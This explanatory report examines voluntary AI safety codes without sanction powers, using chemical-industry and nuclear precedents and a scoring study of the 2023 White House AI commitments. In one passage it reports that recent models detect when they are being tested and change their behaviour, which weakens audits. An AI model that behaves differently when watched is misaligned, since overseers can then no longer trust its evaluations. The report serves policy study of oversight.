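# Voluntary AI Safety Codes Without Sanction Powers: What They Can Enforce and What They Have Achieved

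## What a voluntary AI safety code is and how it could work without sanctions

A voluntary AI safety code is a written set of safety practices that organisations are not legally required to follow. Most such codes address the companies that build artificial intelligence, and many single out frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard it against theft, or to publish a description of its precautions. An organisation that has publicly agreed to follow a code is called a signatory.

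*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of environmental programmes, uses "voluntary" to mean only that no state mandate obliges a firm to join. The firm may still join because customers, campaigners or officials have pressed it hard to do so. Much of what researchers know about voluntary codes comes from pollution control, where the codes spread widely in the 1990s and regulators already collected data on what firms did. AI codes are newer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats them as self-regulation, a label that covers very different arrangements.

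### Four kinds of code

Some codes are pledges that a government or a conference brokers. Officials invite companies, agree a short text with them and announce their names, as the White House did with leading AI companies in July 2023. The text tends to be general because all the participants have to accept it.

A company can also write its own code, called a safety framework, in which it sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and makes if-then commitments. These are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The same company writes the promises, judges whether it has kept them, and can change them.

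A government agency can also publish guidance that anyone may use, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Organisations usually don't sign up to such guidance, so one that ignores it has broken no promise, and there may be no record of how many follow it.

Expert groups also write technical codes. Some of these groups are made up of volunteers, and others are committees of standards bodies such as CEN-CENELEC or ETSI in Europe. Their codes can be specific enough for an engineer to tell whether a system meets them. The best-studied similar code outside AI is ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for how a factory manages its environmental duties. By 2010, about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted it.

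### Inspecting, punishing and legislating

Audit power is the right of a code's owner to check whether signatories do what they promised. Sanction power is the right to penalize a breach, for example with a fine or expulsion. An owner can have one power without the other, although people often speak of "enforcement" as if they came together.

ISO 14001 has extensive monitoring but little power to punish. Outside auditors examine certified plants every year, yet Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), could identify no mechanism for punishing members that fall short. The United Nations Global Compact, a set of ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, is roughly the reverse. According to Berliner and Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2014), its office can remove a company from its list, but only for failing to submit an annual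 report over several years. The Compact relies on self-reporting, which means that signatories write their own accounts of compliance and nobody outside checks them.

A firm can decline either kind of code, but not a statute. The US Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence before a medical device goes on sale, then order a recall or withdraw permission to sell. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares such regimes using three conditions for accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Audit power helps meet the first condition, and sanction power helps meet the third. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong.

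A law with few inspectors can leave firms about as unwatched as a voluntary code does. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) reports that between 1996 and 1998 US regulators inspected less than 1 percent of 122,226 large regulated facilities for air, water and hazardous waste pollution together.

### How a code could change conduct anyway

The most familiar way a code can work without sanctions is through reputation. A firm keeps its promise because customers, investors, staff or officials will think better of it for doing so, or worse of it if it is caught breaking the promise. This motive seems real for ISO 14001, since firms paid between $25,000 and over $100,000 per plant for initial certification. The standard mostly impressed professionals. All nine environmental regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed regarded it as a sign of some commitment, while only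 one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers. Investors might also punish a chemical company for staying out of an industry code yet give it no credit for joining, in which case firms will join but look for the least demanding way to qualify.

Disclosure can also work through comparison. If every signatory publishes the same facts in the same form, a buyer or a journalist can compare them and see who lags. India's Green Rating Project, which graded pulp and paper mills, improved the performance of the largest and dirtiest mills but not of the cleanest, which is roughly what one would expect if embarrassment drove the improvement. Such comparison requires companies to report the same facts, however. The Global Compact required a report to include at least a statement of support, a description of some practical actions and whatever measurements the company had. A survey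 of 40 large companies found that they did not cover all the principles in the same detail.

Some firms fall short because they do not know what good practice is or lack the staff to carry it out. A code may help them by settling on a common practice. The Global Compact was meant to work this way. Its founders called it a learning forum, and its director said that they deliberately kept the entry barrier low so that firms with serious problems could join and improve. *The strength of weakness*, an article on climate policy, makes a careful case for "pseudo-clubs", groups that are easy to enter and weakly policed. Such groups can get firms to measure emissions in the same way, which is useful and which few firms have reason to resist. But the article concludes that "governments will have to finish the job" of getting firms to cut emissions. The parallel with AI is fairly direct, because agreeing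 how to test a model costs a company much less than holding the model back when it fails the test.

The last route is the threat of legislation. Companies may behave well so that politicians see no need for a law, and a code helps them display that behaviour. This can produce real restraint as long as the threat is believable. Critics' central argument against voluntary codes is that a code that calms the public weakens the threat that made firms obey it. Potoski and Prakash find it plausible that codes are set up to head off laws, and cite the administration of George W. Bush, which set up voluntary programmes on global warming in place of mandatory rules. They add that this cannot be the whole explanation, because campaigning groups that distrust industry also set up codes, for instance in forestry and fishing. A programme that began as a way to head off a law may also become more serious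 later.

### Free-riding and the club

All four routes are vulnerable to free-riding, in which a signatory benefits from a code's reputation without bearing the cost of following it. Outsiders cannot tell a signatory that skips the expensive parts from one that does the work, and if enough signatories skip them, the code's reputation becomes worthless to those that comply.

Prakash and Potoski built their account of voluntary programmes around this problem, using James Buchanan's 1965 economic theory of clubs. A golf club, for example, provides something that members can share without using it up and that the club can deny to outsiders. In a voluntary programme, the shared good is the programme's reputation, since every member can use the label and outsiders may not. The "dues" are mainly the cost of meeting the programme's requirements, which gives the public cleaner air or, in the case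 of AI, safer models.

One of the two features of a club that matter most is how much its standards demand. Strict standards make the label mean more but drive firms away, and if every firm holds the label, it no longer sets any of them apart. Even generous rewards may not solve this. Nash found that, among environmental clubs run by governments, those offering the greatest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members.

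The other feature is what Prakash and Potoski call swords, the means of stopping members from shirking. They name three: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. A programme with all three has strong swords. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, say ISO 14001 has a weak sword because it has audits but no evident penalties. The Global Compact's is weaker still, since its reports are unverified and the chance of removal is remote. Monitoring and sanctions make membership more expensive, as Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash (2016) point out for charity codes in *Regulation by Reputation*. But *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring lets firms shirk even where the standards are strong.

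Comparing the two programmes suggests that stronger monitoring and enforcement may change what firms do. Berliner and Prakash followed nearly 3,000 US firms from 2000 to 2010, using several methods to account for differences between firms that joined the Global Compact and those that didn't. Members did worse than non-members on the environmental and human rights measures that are costly to change, and better only on superficial ones. By contrast, among 3,709 US plants subject to air pollution law, ISO 14001 certification cut the time a plant spent in breach of the law by an estimated 7 percent of the year, or about 25 days.

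The second figure is uncertain. Only 151 of the plants held certificates, and they were in breach 11.4 percent of the time on average, against 12.5 percent for the rest, so most of the estimated effect depends on the statistical correction for which plants choose to join. The programmes also differ in more than auditing, since one is a management system for a single site and the other is a list of broad principles. Potoski and Prakash offer the audit explanation as a conjecture. Still, the pattern fits the theory, and the record of Responsible Care, a chemical industry code measured over decades, allows a closer test.

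### A worked example

The logic of the swords fits in one line of arithmetic, which goes back to the economic theory of deterrence that Gary Becker set out for crime in 1968. Suppose a firm saves an amount c by breaking a promise. Outsiders find out with probability p. If they do, the firm loses reputation worth R and pays a fine F, if there is one. A firm that cares only about money keeps the promise when

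p(R + F) ≥ c.

If c = 10, p = 0.2 and R = 30, and there is no fine, the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × 30 = 6. This is less than the 10 the firm saves, so it breaks its promise. If the code's owner gains audit power and inspections raise p to 0.5, the expected loss becomes 15 and the firm complies. A fine of 30 with p still at 0.2 would also be enough, because the expected loss would be 0.2 × 60 = 12.

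Either the power to audit or the power to fine can therefore make the code work, but they are not interchangeable. Because p can never exceed 1, a code with no fine cannot deter a firm whose reputation is worth less than the saving from cheating. An obscure developer with R = 8 would cheat even under perfect inspection. For a well-known firm with R = 30, p only has to reach one in three, and employees or journalists might expose breaches that often without any audit power. This is the best argument for codes without enforcement powers, but it applies only to firms with a lot of reputation to lose and promises whose breach somebody will notice.

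If a rival is about to launch and each week of testing becomes twice as costly, the saving c rises to 20. Neither the audit alone (15) nor the fine alone (12) is then enough, but together they give 0.5 × 60 = 30, and the promise holds. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) studies races of this sort with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when successful ones get copied. In that model, punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off, whereas letting developers choose whether to bind themselves, and punishing those who then break their word, gives good outcomes in every short-term race the model allows. The title may mislead, because joining is voluntary but the good outcomes depend largely on punishment by peers or an institution.

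In real firms, some managers believe in the precautions and would take them even if p were zero. Others break promises by accident because nobody at the company knew what the promises required, and a training manual will help them more than a fine. The model's more serious omission is probably vagueness. If a company has promised "appropriate" testing, an auditor with full access may still be unable to say that it broke the promise, and then neither p nor F has any effect. A company that wrote its own code can also amend it before it becomes a constraint. Potoski and Prakash describe the general problem that a programme can earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them, because reputations change slowly.

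Inspection may reveal less about AI than it does about factories. Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty technical means of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI systems in use. It found that fifteen already rest on commercial technology, but that they are ready only if the company running the system cooperates. Winning the right to audit could therefore raise p by less than an AI code's owner hoped.

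### What to ask of any code

Six questions help apply these considerations to a particular code. The first three are who wrote it, who funds it, and who updates it and by what procedure. If the signatories drafted the code themselves, readers may suspect that they promised only what they were already doing. Funding matters because inspectors and secretariats need salaries, and a funder can withdraw. The update procedure matters because AI changes quickly enough to make a good code outdated, but a code that one party can change at will hardly commits that party to anything.

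The fourth question is who checks compliance, and whether the checker can see anything the signatory has not chosen to show. The fifth is what anyone has measured, and most claims of success are weak on this point. Counting signatories measures only recruitment. Signatories may behave better than other firms only because careful firms are the ones that sign, so the useful comparison is with what the same firms would have done without the code, which is hard to establish outside an experiment. The last question is what happened to the code. A legislature may have turned it into law, a successor may have replaced it, its signatories may have drifted away, or it may still be online with nobody responsible for maintaining it.

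## Responsible Care, a chemical industry code measured over decades

Economists have several times compared companies that signed Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, with similar companies that did not. They could do so because US law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year. The code began with no outside inspection and with a penalty that its owner never used. Nobody has yet made such a comparison for an AI safety code.

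### What the industry promised after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Chemical companies unconnected to the plant soon suffered too. Insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Trade associations seem to need this kind of trouble before they act, since Nash observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

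The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Membership was voluntary, and the association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices, from emergency planning with neighbours to the safe transport of chemicals.

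The codes required firms to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for the lack of expulsions was that antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

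### Pollution: members against non-members

King and Lenox tested two competing predictions. Members should clean up faster than outsiders if meetings, shared know-how and embarrassment in front of other chief executives can replace penalties, but more slowly if firms use membership to hide poor performance.

The study followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of factory emissions. It weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

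The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their size and branch of the industry. They also improved more slowly after 1990. In the firm-level estimates, outsiders' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before (a coefficient of 0.108), while members' emissions fell under 2 points faster (after an offsetting coefficient of −0.091). On the relative score, members improved by 0.045 a year less than outsiders, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes.

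That second gap is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm's years inside the programme with its own years outside, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this test had little data. The result supports the conclusion that Responsible Care did not speed its members up, but it is only weak evidence that the programme slowed them down.

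King and Lenox attribute the result to free-riding. They add that the members were mainly protecting their reputation. A fisherman who overfishes has fewer fish to catch, but a chemical firm that pollutes loses only if people think worse of it, so its trade association can serve it by trying to improve public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

Responsible Care may also have led companies outside it to improve. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards non-members. If that pushed non-members to improve, comparing them with members would make the code look less effective than it was.

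Firms also chose whether to join, and if the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution were the most eager to sign up, the code would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant's owner joins but have no direct effect on that plant's pollution. Suppose Dow Chemical joins the programme because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although the pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect emissions in Louisiana.

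With this method and 3,278 plants observed between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equaled roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because an earlier version of the paper, with 2,735 plants, found no reliable average difference in pollution per employee, and increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the analysis. But neither version found evidence that membership reduced pollution on average.

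### Accidents: a different answer

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted work-related accidents, which they describe as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent.

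A second method, which pairs each member plant with a non-member that has similar recorded characteristics, gives a fall of only 0.66 per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. The first method also gives an estimated fall of 5.75 per 100 plants for accidents involving process safety or a breach of the code, which is odd because a narrower class of accidents should not normally fall by more than accidents as a whole. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. Even the lower figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

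The code probably reduced accidents but not pollution because an accident hurts the company that has it. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined share prices after 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident, with three or four injuries, cost the firm responsible about 1.4 percent of its market value within five days, and the death of an employee cost it a further 2.6 percent. Managers therefore already had a reason to prevent accidents, and the code could show them how. They had less reason to prevent a small increase in pollution, which appeared only in a government database.

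Barnett and King also measured how much an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry. The loss was about 0.3 percent before Bhopal, 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost nothing afterwards. Most of the improvement came from accidents at member firms, and non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did. Barnett and King think the cause was better communication, since firms ran thousands of plant tours and the association spent millions on advertising. The code thus helped the industry's reputation while members' pollution got no better than anyone else's. Critics of voluntary codes fear this outcome, although the accident figures suggest that the reassurance had some basis.

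### What outside certification changed

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code obliged them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

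Meanwhile, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the share of the original Responsible Care activities covered by government rules grew from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002. In 2002 the association overhauled the programme and decided to require certification by outside auditors, who began work in 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and must renew its certificate every three years. The research may have contributed to these changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

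If the poor results were due to missing audits, certification should have improved them. There was some reason for optimism because the association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, which seemed to have done some good. Two studies tested the idea with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among non-members after 2005 from the change among members over the same years to remove trends common to both groups.

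Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), the published version of the pollution study, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) took the same approach to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. The 2013 draft of the pollution study had contained some sign that certified plants were pulling ahead in 2009 and 2010, but two late years, both disturbed by a recession, are weak evidence of a delayed benefit.

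Emissions fell after certification, but they fell at much the same pace elsewhere in the industry, so the drop cannot be attributed to certification. Auditors checked that a company had a management system and was working towards its own goals, but they were not required to find that emissions had dropped. By 2005 the law also required most of what the code did, so an audit could add less. The 2014 draft on accidents offers another explanation, that safety had already stopped improving faster among members than elsewhere. Its analysis could no longer find the accident benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other plants had caught up.

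So outside audits, one of the "swords" of club theory, did little by themselves here. They might have done more if the auditors had measured emissions or if an adverse report had led to a real loss.

### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry built something closer to that. After a serious accident at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, as a presidential panel had recommended. INPO's founding chairman said the accident had made each plant owner "a hostage of each other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account, takes its title from that remark.

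INPO sends every plant teams that include experienced staff borrowed from other companies. According to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, each team's report stays confidential, but INPO can take a poor one up through the company to its board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown. INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

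Much of that authority depends on the powers of the federal regulator and insurers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own legal duty to check that plants follow the rules, according to an NRC document on INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the agency, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency the "gorilla in the closet". Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, plant owners share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants, and the nuclear commentator Jack Devanney writes that insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO.

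Rees judged the arrangement highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The evidence for this is of a weaker kind than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every nuclear operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. A regulator in the background also helps only while it keeps doing its own work. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an agency official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

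### How far AI developers resemble either industry

Frontier model developers, like nuclear operators, are few. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, compared with some 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's chemical data, and a few firms can watch one another more easily. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists reasons why its model may not work elsewhere, and most of them concern rivalry. In Ellis's account, utilities served separate regions, ran nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so one company's engineers could walk through another's plant. An AI company that allowed such visits would show competitors the methods its lead depends on.

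Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry, and the evidence from chemical companies' share prices makes this plausible. That shared risk would give developers a reason to write a common code and to care whether their rivals keep it. Each would still be tempted to free-ride, and Trout expects the race for market share to strengthen that temptation.

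Safety is harder to measure in AI than in either industry. Outsiders can count pounds of arsenic, hospital admissions and reactor shutdowns in the same way at every company, but AI has no public register of comparable figures on how dangerous each company's models are or how often its precautions fail. King and Lenox, who studied one of the most measured industries, remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. Researchers would struggle to tell whether a code for AI had worked as well as Responsible Care did on accidents or as badly as it did on pollution.

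The lack of a regulator may matter most. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no agency that licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so a private inspectorate would have no regulator to send a bad report to. The same issue came up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

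Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks insurers could supply part of what is missing. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers, that would cover catastrophic losses and inspect its members because it would pay for their failures. This would tie developers together financially, as nuclear operators are, but Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without a law requiring developers to buy the cover.

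## The 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 election accord

There is no public register for AI companies like the one for chemical plants, so outsiders checking whether a company has kept a promise usually have to start from what the company publishes. Researchers have used such material to score the commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023 and the accord against deceptive AI in elections that technology companies launched in Munich in February 2024.

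### What the companies promised the White House

On July 21, 2023, President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce their voluntary AI commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made much the same commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

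The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack a system to find dangerous behaviour. The red-teaming had to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and harms to society such as bias. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

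On security, the companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and all a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who report faults. To earn public trust, they agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each major new model, study the harm AI may do to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

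Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A company either has a programme for detecting insider threats or doesn't. But the companies also committed "generally" to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", and nearly any large firm could point to something it does under those headings. They also promised to build AI that tackles society's greatest challenges, which they would probably want to do anyway.

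In July, the commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. That wording would have exempted most of the companies that signed in September, since a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce might never build the most powerful model in the world. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore covered any model stronger than the company's own best one. But companies now had to pay attention to risks such as weapons and hacking only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

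Neither version required a company to report on how it was keeping the pledge as a whole. In its public reports on new models, a company had to disclose its red-teaming and safety procedures, but it could omit matters such as how it protected its model weights. The commitments set no deadline and provided for no inspector, penalty or office to receive information. The companies merely "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect, and nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened.

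In the July text, officials called the pledge "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the pledge, says the administration knew voluntary pledges alone would not be enough. Its role as an interim measure is probably its best defence, since a president can get seven rivals to agree on precautions much faster than Congress can pass a law. Several people made a similar case in Transformer's one-year check on the pledge, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. They valued its speed and flexibility, and said it let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules at work. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, welcomed the promises in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped that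 binding measures would follow.

That defence depends on legislation being passed. Tech Policy Press's *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned at the time that US legislation might take a long time, and that the commitments were vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies complied. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored sixteen companies on them, giving 480 judgements.

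A company scored 1 on an indicator if material it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. It scored 0 if that material was insufficient or the researchers found none. The researchers read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for others. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. About half of the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The actual agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. The four researchers settled the remaining cases by discussion. A gap of one or two indicators between companies, such as OpenAI's 25 and Anthropic's 24, means very little.

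OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 percent in their published abstract and 53.3 percent in their detailed results. The average varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
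| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights come from an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero, including Palantir. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9 percent and leaves ten companies at zero. By either count, most of the companies had published no evidence that they protected their weights as promised.

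The evidence on red-teaming is nearly as limited. Seven of the sixteen companies had published evidence that their own staff attacked their models, and eight had evidence of testing by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks on the list. They were also the only companies to score for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

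### What a zero means

The companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were complying, except for what belonged in the reports on new models. A company could have guarded its weights perfectly, kept quiet about it and scored zero. Wang and colleagues accept this but defend their choice because the pledges were public and prominent, the companies say they favour transparency, and each company can always improve its score by publishing more. Penalising companies for not disclosing also gives them a reason to disclose. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older ranking of telecommunications and internet companies, which found that the ranking gave campaigners information they could use.

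The price of this choice is that the scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct in either direction. Suppose that a share q of companies really does what it promised, that a share d of those companies publishes evidence of it, and that nobody makes a false claim. The average score is then

s = q × d.

For model weights, the score s is 17 percent, or about one in six. If every company that protects its weights publishes evidence, one company in six protects them. If a third of those that protect their weights publish evidence, half of all companies protect them. If a sixth publish evidence, every company protects its weights. The score is consistent with all three cases.

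The case for secrecy is most plausible for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that companies that disclose little are careless.

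A zero counts more heavily against a company on red-teaming and on reports about new models, because the companies had promised to publish in those areas. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. But according to the longer version of the paper, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations, although the commitment asked for them. This low number is the study's best evidence of broken promises, but a company that released no model within the scope of the pledge owed no report. Inflection, which signed the narrower July version, may be such a company.

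Scores based on disclosure can also be too generous. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its own documents. Transformer, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, and that a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so these reports could not affect the score. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

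The study had no category for promises that did not apply to a company, and this distorted the scores in both directions. Eight of the sixteen companies make no models that produce audio or images, yet all eight received full credit for marking such material. Leaving out those indicators for those companies would lower the overall average from 53 to 50 percent. But some companies that largely do not build models received zeros for failing to show that they protected model weights. Wang and colleagues recognise that a single list is a poor fit for such different businesses, and recommend that future pledges set separate duties for each kind of company.

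Looser wording also makes it harder to judge a company's conduct, even when that conduct is known. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward people who report faults, but the reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

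The study also has no baseline. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside their industry's code, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, after they had signed. Some of the practices they credited would surely have existed without the pledge. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that many of the commitments covered things the firms were probably already working on. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report on what they have changed about six months after signing.

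### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The July group had two more months to publish documents, but this can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring date. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the July companies' ordinary business better. This seems right, since the commitments focus on weapons, hacking and self-copying models, which matter more to a developer of large general models than to a company that sells design or sales software.

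Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other companies. This adds little to the previous comparison because both rest on almost the same companies. The forum's six members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is the July group without Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, well below the September average.

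One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early had no effect by itself. The forum may have helped its members, because it publishes technical reports on how to put safety commitments into practice. But its members were also among the richest companies in the field, and had staff to test models and write up the results. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

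### Who still follows the White House pledge

Biden followed the pledge with an executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded after returning to office. Nobody revoked the companies' commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, and they formally remain in place, but no government office appears to be following them up. The White House page that announced the September signatories is now archived under a notice that it is historical material "frozen in time".

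The nearest thing to a successor is the Commerce Department unit that Biden's order created, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models before release under separate agreements with individual companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI first signed theirs in 2024 and that the government has since renegotiated them to match Trump's AI action plan. The 2026 announcement also covered Google, Microsoft and xAI, which never publicly signed the 2023 pledge. Unlike the pledge, these agreements give officials a chance to examine a model themselves, but they do not make anyone responsible for checking the pledge's other promises.

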